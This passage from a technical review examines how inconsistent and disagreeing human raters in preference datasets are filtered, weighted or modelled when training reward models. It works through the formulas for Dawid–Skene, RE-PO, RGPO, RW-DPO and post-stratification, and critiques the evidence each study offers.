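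PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent in meaning. On those, a rater's two scores differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of cases, but by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, but in 8% of cases the rater scored it more than 15 points lower than the other.

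The effect of wording varied between pairs. For the reactor prompts, the average rating was 79.6 for one version and 64.7 for the other, so averaging over raters would leave a 15-point wording effect in the data. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters scored the two more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3, so averaging would mostly remove the inconsistency. It's also debatable whether the app prompts were equivalent, since only one included the words "without exploiting them", and the researchers treated a similar statement of good intentions as a real difference in another pair. The percentages are rough because there were only seven pairs and one researcher decided the right answers.

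### Does removing inconsistent raters remove unusual views?

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each rater. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For every theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

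inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many scores drawn at random from all that rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference. Most raters averaged below 1.

The paper's main claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100, but its details support smaller effects. The 13.19 points are the difference in mean rating between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that, or 6.6 points.

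To label each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the harm score was above 50. Compared with votes from the whole pool, 17 of the 150 labels (11%) flipped when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Only adding the two counts gives a figure close to 18.6%, and the second count comes from removing the consistent raters. The paper also doesn't report how many labels would flip after removing a random half, a comparison needed to show that inconsistency caused the flips.

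The less consistent raters, who would be removed, also tended to be more permissive. A rater's inconsistency ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm score. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that unstable answers bias the labels towards permissiveness. But the measure may be flawed, because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote versions of the same request that ranged from harmless to extremely harmful.

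If every theme contains prompts that deserve scores of 10, 50 and 90, a rater who scores everything about self-harm at 90 and everything about finance at 20 has a ratio of 0. A rater who reads each prompt closely and gives the deserved scores has a ratio of about 1, the same as someone who answers at random. The filter would keep the first rater and remove the careful one. Filtering on this kind of ratio can therefore remove raters who pay attention to detail along with unstable ones, and it is especially likely to remove a permissive rater who makes exceptions for the worst requests.

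So this filter probably removes some real views, though the data can't show how many. PluriHarms would need exact repeats to show which permissive raters would give the same scores again. Checking the removed raters' demographics wouldn't settle the matter either, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, politics and education hardly predicted inconsistency. A filter could therefore make the pool stricter about harm while leaving its demographics almost unchanged. Their study leaves open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

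Exact repeats are a fairer basis for filtering, because a person with unusual views can repeat their answers as easily as anyone else. They still favor some raters, since someone who gives every prompt 100 will always look consistent, while someone with mixed feelings may score the same prompt higher or lower the second time. Before removing anyone, a developer should compare the average answers of the raters who would stay and those who would be removed. If these differ, giving the less consistent raters a lower weight loses less information than dropping them. Dawid–Skene weighting, which estimates each rater's accuracy from the pool's own labels, can be harder on minority tastes because it doesn't measure whether raters agree with themselves.

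### What raters disagree about

Some disagreements are visible in the responses themselves. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2024) studied two datasets in which several raters compared each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so the researchers had to get the full set.

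They then read samples of disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors or invented facts | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
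| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than error. The table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. When one response is long and the other short, raters may disagree for reasons other than length. No rater judged the same pair twice, so what looks like a preference for short responses could have been a passing impression.

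Some raters may also have been happy with either response. A forced choice records a disagreement when two such raters pick different ones. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each response separately. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of prompts a majority accepted more than one response. The question of when Malaysia became independent, for example, has two defensible answers, because Malaya became independent in 1957 but Malaysia in its wider form dates from 1963.

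Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner hides legitimate views rooted in different cultures and regions. Their data show that people often accept several answers, which ordinary preference labels can't record, but they don't show that different groups accept different answers. Raters accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each rater had a 65% chance of accepting any response, regardless of its content or their own background, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response accepted by a majority. Showing a difference between groups would require comparing agreement within and between them, and three randomly assigned raters per prompt are too few for that.

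### Whether reward models notice

In theory, a reward model should give disputed pairs small score gaps. To see whether reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained several based on Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. They also tested two larger published reward models on MultiPref.

Their measure is how often a model gives a smaller score gap to a randomly chosen disputed pair than to a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing would score 50%. The standard reward models scored between 40% and 49%, so their score gaps were generally no smaller on disputed pairs. Training on every rater's label didn't help, even though it avoids majority voting, which turns a three-to-one split into a clear win. This training made the MultiPref model less confident about agreed pairs, lowering its average probability for the higher-scoring response from 0.79 to 0.67,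 but no better at recognising disputed ones.

Reward models that predict a range of scores did somewhat better. The best version reached 62% on MultiPref and picked the preferred response as accurately as an ordinary model. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how raters would spread their scores from one to five reached 65%. These models can flag some disputes for human review but will miss many others. AI judges had a similar problem. One judge picked a winner in 74% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often in disputed pairs (57%) than in agreed ones (65%).

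Researchers have since looked for stable tastes by following the same people over several conversations. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 PRISM ratings from 1,396 people. Raters differed consistently in how much they rewarded certain features, above all length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. This supports the idea that many disputes about length partly reflect stable tastes and are not just noise.

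Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, so they could estimate each rater's preferences only roughly. Adding personal information improved predictions of unseen choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole pool improved them by 1.11 points.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *PRISM-X*, which invited 530 people from the original PRISM pool back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred a model tuned to their own earlier ratings over an untuned one, but it did only marginally better than a model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. Tastes may have changed in two years, or a few conversations may not have been enough to learn them from. Training on pooled ratings can also pick up some differences between people indirectly, because people with different tastes tend to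 ask different questions.

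## Weighting raters by how well they match the consensus

When several raters label the same pair, developers often combine their answers into one consensus label before training. The simplest way is majority vote. Other methods estimate how often each rater is right and give more weight to accurate raters. Preference data rarely include known correct answers, so these methods estimate accuracy from how well a rater's answers match everyone else's. This is a good way to catch careless raters, but it can also remove a minority's preferences from the consensus labels.

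### From majority vote to accuracy weights

Majority vote counts every rater equally. If three raters each pick the better response 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such raters, it is right 90% of the time. But if one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time. The developer would do better to use the first rater's choices alone.

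The best weights follow from probability theory. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better response before anyone votes, and that a rater with accuracy a picks the better one with probability a. A vote for A from this rater is then a/(1 − a) times as likely if A is better as it is if B is better. Because the mistakes are independent, we can multiply these ratios across raters. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

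ln( P(A is better) / P(B is better) ) = Σ sⱼ ln( aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ) )

Here sⱼ is +1 if rater j voted for A and −1 if they voted for B. Each rater's reliability weight is therefore ln(a/(1 − a)).

The 90% rater gets a weight of 2.20, and the 60% raters get 0.41 each. If the first rater picks A and the other two pick B, the sum is 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39, so A is the better response with probability 0.80. Six 60% raters would have to agree to outvote the 90% rater. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

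### Dawid–Skene: estimating accuracy without an answer key

To use these weights, a developer has to know how accurate each rater is. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the accuracies and the true labels together. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, set out the procedure for preference data. It has four steps:

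1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the share of votes for each answer.
2. Treat that guess as the truth and estimate each rater's confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer when each answer is true.
3. Use the confusion matrices to re-estimate the probability of each true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models that contain unobserved quantities. In symbols, step 2 is

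C(t, k) = Σ γᵢ(t) · [rater answered k on item i] / Σ γᵢ(t)

where γᵢ(t) is the current probability that item i's true label is t, the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over the items that the rater labelled. Step 3 is

γᵢ(t) ∝ π(t) × Π Cⱼ(t, rater j's answer on item i)

where π(t) is the overall share of items with label t, and the product runs over the raters who labelled item i.

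Suppose five raters mark six responses as unsafe (U) or safe (S). The last three columns of the table give the estimated probability that a response is unsafe.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Start | After 1 iteration | After 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | U | U | U | S | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 2 | U | U | S | U | U | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 3 | S | S | S | U | S | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
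| 4 | S | S | U | S | S | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 5 | U | U | S | S | S | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 6 | S | S | S | S | U | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2.6 unsafe responses and 3.4 safe ones. Rater 1 marked responses 1, 2 and 5 as unsafe, so this rater's estimated rate of catching unsafe responses is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4)/2.6, or 77%. The same calculation gives the rest of the next table.

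| Rater | Unsafe responses caught, iteration 1 | Safe responses passed, iteration 1 | Unsafe responses caught, iteration 2 | Safe responses passed, iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 77% | 71% | 93% | 85% |
| 3 and 5 | 38% | 71% | 36% | 69% |
| 4 | 69% | 65% | 73% | 68% |

For response 5, raters 1 and 2 said unsafe and the others said safe. The first iteration weighs

unsafe: 0.43 × 0.77² × 0.62 × 0.31 × 0.62 ≈ 0.030

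safe: 0.57 × 0.29² × 0.71 × 0.65 × 0.71 ≈ 0.016

so the probability that it is unsafe is 0.030/(0.030 + 0.016), or about 0.65. The majority called this response safe, but by the second iteration the method gives it a 91% chance of being unsafe. With more iterations, raters 1 and 2 approach perfect scores, and the votes of raters 3 and 5 stop making any difference.

Six responses are too few to justify that much confidence. Raters 1 and 2 got high scores because they agreed with each other every time, but they would also have agreed if they shared a mistaken idea of what is unsafe.

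The result also depends on the starting guess. Each iteration improves the fit to the data or leaves it unchanged, but the process can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. If we had started from majority labels instead of vote shares, response 5 would have stayed labeled safe in every iteration. Rater 4 marked as unsafe both of the responses that the majority considered unsafe, so we would have estimated in the first iteration that rater 4 never misses an unsafe response, and rater 4 marked response 5 safe.

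### Ten raters and a minority taste

Now suppose ten raters compare pairs of responses. They all agree on half of the pairs. On the other half, seven prefer one kind of response and the same three always prefer the other, as might happen if one response offers religious comfort and the other secular comfort. All ten rate carefully and would give the same answers if asked again.

If we start Dawid–Skene from the vote shares, the popular response in a disputed pair has a 70% chance of being "correct". Each of the seven is then right on all of the agreed pairs and, in effect, on 70% of the disputed ones, which makes 85% overall. Each of the three scores 65%. Their weights are 1.73 and 0.62, so the log-odds for a disputed pair are

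7 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.62 ≈ 10.3

After one iteration, a 70/30 split in opinion has become a probability of 99.997%. In the next iteration, the three are counted as right on the agreed pairs and wrong on almost all the others, so their estimated accuracy is 50% and their weight is zero.

Collecting more pairs of the same sort would only make the 50% estimate more precise. If the groups disagreed on 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the three raters' accuracy would be 40% and their weight would be −0.41, so each vote they cast for a response would count against it.

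Training a reward model on all ten labels gives a disputed pair a score gap of 0.85, whereas training on the 99.997% gives a gap of 10.3. The developer's list of reliability scores would also give three careful raters the same scores as people tossing coins. The full set of labels would distinguish the two groups, because coin-tossers would also disagree with everyone on the easy pairs, but a single score per rater doesn't show this.

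Dawid–Skene assumes that each pair has one true answer and that, given that answer, raters make their errors independently. Both assumptions fail here. Matters of taste have no one true answer, and the three raters' supposed errors all fall on the same pairs. The seven agree on those pairs because they share a taste, but the method counts their votes as seven separate pieces of evidence.

### When there is a right answer

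The gains can be substantial when the assumptions hold. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) studied how to sort shop products for inflation statistics. In this task, a category's definition settles whether "icing sugar" belongs with granulated sugar. Beskorovainyi simulated 12 raters labelling 1,500 items, with three, five or seven votes per item. Five raters were experts (85–97% accurate), five were mediocre (58–72%), and two were right at most half the time. Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote.

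The gap shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points without the two worst raters. It grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters missed valid products more often than they accepted invalid ones, an imbalance that a confusion matrix can capture. Better labels also improved the classifiers, but by less. One type of classifier gained 1.2 to 1.8 points on F1, a combined measure of missed items and false alarms, and a simpler type gained less than one point.

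The study also tested a weighting rule that a real system had used and found that it hardly improved on majority vote. Each rater's weight started at 1, rose by 0.1 for each agreement with the consensus, up to a maximum of 2, and fell by 0.1 for each disagreement. The weight of anyone who agrees more than half the time drifts up to the maximum, so experts and mediocre raters ended with the same median weight of 2.0. Beskorovainyi recommends log-odds weights like the ones above for developers who want a single number per rater, because they don't level off this way.

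These results show what Dawid–Skene can do when its assumptions are true, but not how often those assumptions hold for real raters. In the simulation, every item had one correct label and the raters' errors were independent. With three votes per item, each simulated rater also supplied about 375 labels, which provided plenty of evidence about each rater.

### Reliability weights in preference training

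Dawid–Skene needs several labels per item, but most preference datasets have one label per pair. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen, Paul Bennett and two co-authors published in 2013, gets around this by combining rater reliability with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater k picks A over B) = ηₖ σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(s_B − s_A)

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two responses, and ηₖ is the probability that rater k reports the underlying preference instead of its opposite. Fitting the model estimates the scores and the reliabilities together. If A leads by two points, a perfectly reliable rater picks A 88% of the time, and a rater with η of 0.9 picks it about 80% of the time. A rater with η of 0.5 picks it 50% of the time, so that rater's labels have no effect on the scores. Raters don't need to label the same pairs, as long as shared responses link their comparisons. In Crowd-BT, picking a response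 that is only slightly behind does little to lower a rater's estimated reliability.

In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) put the language model's own preferences in place of the item scores. For each label, they calculate the probability that it is correct:

w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) )

p is the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's choice, and η is the rater's estimated reliability. Training then treats the label as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w, and it moves η towards the average w of that rater's labels.

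If one of the three minority raters has η at the paper's starting value of 0.9 and the model gives this rater's choice a probability of 30%, w is 0.79, and the label still counts mostly as intended. If training sharpens the model until the probability is 5%, w falls to 0.32, and the same label now pushes the model away from the rater's choice. Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities match the true preferences exactly, which they acknowledge is an idealisation. They also warn that RE-PO might put too much trust in wrong labels if the model starts out badly misaligned.

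Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), from Huang and colleagues, runs Dawid–Skene with three possible answers: one response, the other, or a tie. It drops the pairs that come out as ties, trains on the estimated winner of each remaining pair, and gives pairs with more disagreement less weight. If P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one response, the weight is

½ ( tanh(1 − H) + 1 ), where H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

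A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.50. RGPO uses average accuracy here instead of log-odds, so the three minority raters' votes would still count about half as much as other people's, and a seven-to-three pair would get a weight of roughly 0.65. The lower weight softens the failure by making the pair matter less in training, but training still pushes the model to prefer the majority's response instead of teaching it that the right answer is 70/30. Huang and colleagues write that they don't mean the estimated preference as an objectively correct answer, but it has the same effect as one in training.

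*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO), by Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), weights each comparison without regard to who made it. A comparison keeps its full weight of 1 if the model scores the rater's preferred response above the other one or only slightly below it. The weight falls as the preferred response scores further below the other, and at 0 the model is trained as if the rater had chosen the other response.

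The table summarises how the researchers tested the three methods. Most gains are in win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. "Adjusted" means corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Method | Labels in the tests | Gain | Real rater disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback (AI feedback), treated as coming from one rater; MultiPref, from 227 raters | Up to 7.0 points on UltraFeedback; 3.0 and 4.4 points adjusted on MultiPref | On MultiPref only |
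| RGPO | MultiPref; HelpSteer2, without rater identities | 0.1 to 11.7 points, adjusted | Yes, but with known raters only on MultiPref |
| RW-DPO | UltraFeedback with 10–30% of labels flipped at random | Average win rate of 54.1% against a model trained on unflipped labels; 40.7% for ordinary DPO | No |

RE-PO's seven-point gain depends on its settings. With η starting at 0.9, adding RE-PO to DPO training raised Mistral-7B's adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. When Cao and colleagues started η at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead, the win rate reached only about 31%. The paper's main results use 0.9, the value that did best when tested on the same benchmark, so part of the gain may come from tuning. The MultiPref results are more relevant because they come from people who really disagreed.

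RGPO's largest gain came partly from recovering losses caused by SimPO, a variant of DPO. Training Llama 3 with SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut its unadjusted win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. RGPO raised it to 25.6%, which is still lower than with no training. With ordinary DPO on MultiPref, RGPO's adjusted gains were 2.8 points for Llama 3 and 1.1 for Qwen2.5. Since HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. Each reliability score therefore covers a mix of people and is weak evidence about any one of them.

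RGPO also discards much more data than equal weighting of the votes does, because it treats more pairs as ties (29% on MultiPref, compared with 12%). Some of its benefit may therefore come from leaving out disputed pairs, which wouldn't require knowing which raters are reliable. Huang and colleagues showed that dropping the pairs on which raters felt least confident helps less, but a comparison with dropping the most evenly split pairs would be more informative. On MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to raters who had labelled very few pairs, so a low score there may only reflect a lack of evidence.

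Random flips are an easier test than disagreements of taste because they follow no pattern. Even so, when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the unflipped ones. RW-DPO also reached a 52.8% win rate when no labels had been flipped, so its advantage doesn't come only from reducing the effect of flipped labels. In a simulation where the flips depended on a feature of the responses, which is closer to a difference of taste, RW-DPO estimated the direction of preference only slightly better than ordinary DPO did (an error of 0.57 compared with 0.59). Both had errors of about 0.38 when the flips were random.

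Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what a single label can reveal. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, even someone who knows the true score gap d will misjudge whether a label was flipped with probability at least

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

For a pair that divides people 70/30, this is 30%. RW-DPO can't distinguish a minority rater's sincere choice from a flipped label, because both contradict what the model has learned from the other raters.

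As in Ali and colleagues' experiments, the gains were measured by automatic scoring, here with AI judges or a reward model. A judge that matches the majority's preferences will score a method higher for suppressing the minority's preferences, whether or not the method removes any errors. The three papers therefore support the claim that reliability weights improve benchmark scores, but they don't show whether the model became worse for the minority.

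### Choosing pairs by agreement

Developers can also use consensus to choose training data. In *From Individual to Common*, Yin and Shi (2026) built a dataset called Donkey, in which the two responses to each prompt differ only subtly. They separated the preferences that several judges shared from those of individual judges, and found that training on the shared preferences was significantly more data-efficient, probably because a pattern that several judges follow is easier to learn from a few examples than one judge's preferences. This doesn't show that the individual preferences are mistakes. A developer can reasonably start with the shared preferences to build a model that most people like, but will also need the individual ones if the model should adapt to different users.

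*RA-DPO*, by Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026), found no such advantage with human labels. The researchers used 6,920 social media posts that six people had each marked as sexist or not. Training GPT-4o on the 30% of training posts with the highest reliability scores, which depended mostly on rater agreement, gave the same F1 (0.821) as training on all of them. But random subsets of the same size did as well as the selected ones, so the task apparently didn't need much data. Training only on posts that split the raters three to three, which makes the "correct" label close to arbitrary, lowered F1 from the untrained model's 0.724 to 0.653.

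Agreement was more useful for deciding when the model should leave a post to a human. GPT-4o was 96.2% accurate when it answered only the half of the posts with the best combined score for rater agreement and model confidence, compared with 87.9% when posts were chosen by confidence alone. Some of this improvement is automatic, because leaving out posts without a clear majority label makes the rest easier to get "right". When agreement was instead predicted from the text, as it would have to be for new posts that nobody has rated, accuracy fell to 88.7%.

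### Checking raters against experts or themselves

Instead of inferring reliability from the other raters, a company can check each rater directly. The usual way is to have an expert relabel some of the rater's pairs. Another is to repeat some pairs, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare these checks with a simple model in which a rater pays attention to a share η of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. The chances of agreement are

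with an expert: ½ + 2η (p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

with the rater's own earlier answer: ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where p and pₑ are the probabilities that an attentive rater and the expert pick response A, and δ measures how much an attentive rater wavers.

Suppose opinion is 70/30 on every pair and the expert always picks the more popular response. A fully attentive rater will agree with the expert 70% of the time, and one who pays attention to 80% of the pairs will agree 66% of the time. For this four-point difference to be twice its standard error, the expert has to check about 560 pairs. With δ at 0.1, the same two raters will repeat their own answers 95% and 86% of the time, and about 60 repeated pairs are enough to meet the same threshold.

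Liu and colleagues reached similar conclusions with real data. For three of four preference datasets, they estimated that an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 of each rater's labels to tell reliably whether the rater was paying attention, even under optimistic assumptions. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, that is enough checking that the company might as well pay the expert to label the pairs instead. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

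Companies can tie pay to the results of these checks, so the checks influence raters as well as measuring them. Liu and colleagues find that pay that rises steadily with measured quality needs fewer checks than an all-or-nothing bonus to get close to the ideal outcome. But if the bonus depends on agreement with an expert, a rater with unusual tastes can earn more by guessing what the expert would choose. Paying raters for giving the same answer when a question is repeated avoids this, but it also rewards simple rules such as always picking the longer response.

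In the example with ten raters, an expert who shares the majority's taste would agree with each of the three minority raters on only half of the pairs, the same rate as with someone tossing a coin. Showing raters the same pairs twice would distinguish the minority raters from the coin tosser, because each minority rater would nearly always repeat their first answer.

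## Adjusting for a pool that differs from the users

A pool of careful, consistent raters can still have different tastes from the people who will use the model. Contractors and crowdworkers are easier to recruit than a cross-section of the public. A reward model learns the mix of tastes in its labels, and developers can correct that mix by giving some groups' labels more weight. They can also model raters separately and decide afterwards how to combine their predicted ratings.

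### Weighting groups to match a population

Survey researchers correct unrepresentative samples with post-stratification. They sort people into groups, such as age bands, and give everyone in a group the weight

w = P / S

where P is the group's share of the target population and S is its share of the sample. In the example of the grieving user, 90% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 choose the secular response. Suppose that group 1 supplies 80% of the labels but makes up only half of the users. Its labels get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and group 2's get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted share for the secular response is 55% instead of 76%, and the score gap falls from 1.15 to 0.20.

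A developer can apply the weights by multiplying each label's loss by its weight during training. S should then be the group's share of the labels, not of the raters, because raters who label more have more influence on the loss.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) copy labels instead, which works with any training program. In their main example, six raters of type A and three of type B label each item, but the population is half A and half B. The weights are 0.5 ÷ (2/3) = 0.75 for type A and 0.5 ÷ (1/3) = 1.5 for type B. Only the ratio between weights matters, so they multiply both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. Each type B label then appears twice, which gives six labels from each type. Weights that aren't whole numbers after scaling need rounding. For example, weights of 1 and 1.4 would both round to 1 unless the developer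 first multiplied them by five to get 5 and 7.

They tested this in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets. For each tweet, they took 12 people's answers on whether it was offensive and calculated the share p who said yes. They invented type A raters, who say yes with probability p − β, and type B raters, who do so with probability p + β, keeping both probabilities between 0 and 1. They varied β from 0.05 to 0.30. The last column of the table shows the expected share of yes answers for a tweet with p = 0.5 and β = 0.30.

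| Training data | Type A labels | Type B labels | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 | 40% |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 | 35% |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each used twice | 50% |

Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset. They measured calibration as the average difference between the model's predicted probability and p. Calibration was worse with the unbalanced pools and declined further as β grew. The adjusted data did about as well as the balanced data. F1, which is calculated from yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed between the four datasets, because a prediction that drops from 0.8 to 0.7 is still a yes. Developers who check only accuracy could therefore miss the effect of an unbalanced pool. This matters for reward models because both the size and the direction of a score gap affect training.

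The results for hate speech, which raters reported much less often, were unclear. The adjustment didn't improve calibration or F1, and for β between 0.10 and 0.20 the balanced data had the worst calibration. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of the simulation, and the design may explain most of it. If nobody called a tweet hate speech, p is 0. With β at 0.20, type A raters still never say yes, but type B raters do so 20% of the time. The share of yes answers is then 10% in the balanced pool and 6.7% in the unbalanced pool, so the unbalanced pool looks better against a benchmark of 0, although it represents the simulated population less well. On tweets with p between 0.4 and 0.6, where this problem can't arise, the adjustment seemed to work for hate speech too.

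The simulation is a favourable test because type explains every systematic difference between its raters. With real people, a developer has to guess which characteristics matter.

### What weighting costs

Copying three people's labels doesn't add three people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the effective number of raters:

effective number = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example with nine raters, this is (6 × 1 + 3 × 2)² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 144/18 = 8. After weighting, the nine raters match the population but provide about as much information as eight equally weighted raters.

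The loss is much larger when a few people have to represent many. Suppose five of 100 raters belong to a group that makes up half the population. Each of them gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each of the other 95 gets 0.526. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 526, so the effective number of raters is 100²/526, or about 19.

Whether that is worth it depends on how much the groups differ. The next table compares the typical error in the estimated share of the population that prefers A, assuming each rater gives one label on the same pair.

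| Prefer A, group of 95 | Prefer A, group of five | Prefer A, population | Error without weights | Error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 55% | 32 points | 9 points |
| 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 5 points | 11 points |

Weighting removes a large bias when the groups differ sharply, but when they nearly agree, there is little bias to remove and the extra noise from weighting doubles the error.

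Much of that noise comes from the quirks of individual raters. If one of the five changes their answer, the estimate moves by ten percentage points, compared with about half a point for one of the other 95. Survey researchers often cap large weights for this reason. A cap of 5 would raise the effective number of raters from 19 to 37, but the small group would then count for a third of the total weight instead of half.

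Weights also can't supply a view that nobody in the pool holds. If a group has no raters, the formula divides by zero. The developer can merge the group with a similar one, but that assumes the two groups have the same tastes. Nor can a large weight correct for raters who are unusual members of their group. For example, five people over 70 who do paid labelling online are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age.

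Post-stratification also needs raters to describe themselves honestly, and Eckman and colleagues warn that raters sometimes give false information. It needs reliable population figures too. A census can describe a country's adults, but a chatbot's users are a different population, and the company that runs it may know little about them.

### Models that keep raters separate

A developer can preserve disagreement by training on the distribution of labels instead of a consensus label. For a pair of responses, this is equivalent to training on every rater's label. Distributions are more useful for rating scales. If all raters give one response a 3, and half give another a 1 while the other half give it a 5, both responses average 3 but their distributions differ. The model still learns the pool's distribution, so an unbalanced pool needs weighting too.

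Predicting each rater separately lets the developer choose the mix of raters after training. In one design from 2022, all raters share a language model that reads the text, but each has an output layer trained only on that person's labels. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used this design for 5,002 raters with about 22 labels each. A simpler method puts a rater's ID number in front of the text. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B this way on ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. On all five tasks, the ID number made the model much better at predicting how raters from the training data would rate new texts.

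It also brought the predicted distributions closer to the real ones, especially for texts the raters disagreed on. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a model that sees only the text must make the same prediction for every rater. A model trained to predict distributions directly would be a tougher comparison.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to combine predictions of individual raters' scores into one decision. The developer decides how many jury seats each group gets, for example six for women and six for men. The program fills the seats with raters drawn from the dataset, predicts how each would score the new text, and averages the predictions. It repeats this process many times and takes the median of the averages. If three juries average 2.1, 2.4 and 3.6, the result is 2.4.

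Allocating jury seats by group makes explicit whose judgments count, and the developer can change the allocation without retraining the model. But it doesn't solve the problem of small groups. If the pool has only five raters from a group, every jury fills that group's seats from the same five people. The developer also has to justify the allocation. It could match the population, but a developer might reasonably give more seats to the people a text insults.

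### Demographic-aware experts

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, build groups into the model itself. Their system, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts. Its input x combines a numerical representation of the text with one of the rater and one of the rater's demographics. A gate scores the experts and passes x to the best two or three, whose outputs it combines:

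g = softmax(Wx + b)

h = Σ gⱼ fⱼ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here W and b are learned parameters, softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and fⱼ(x) is the output of expert j. A final layer turns h into a predicted rating. This design lets raters with similar backgrounds share experts, and the model can learn patterns for combinations of traits, such as older women, without a separate network for each.

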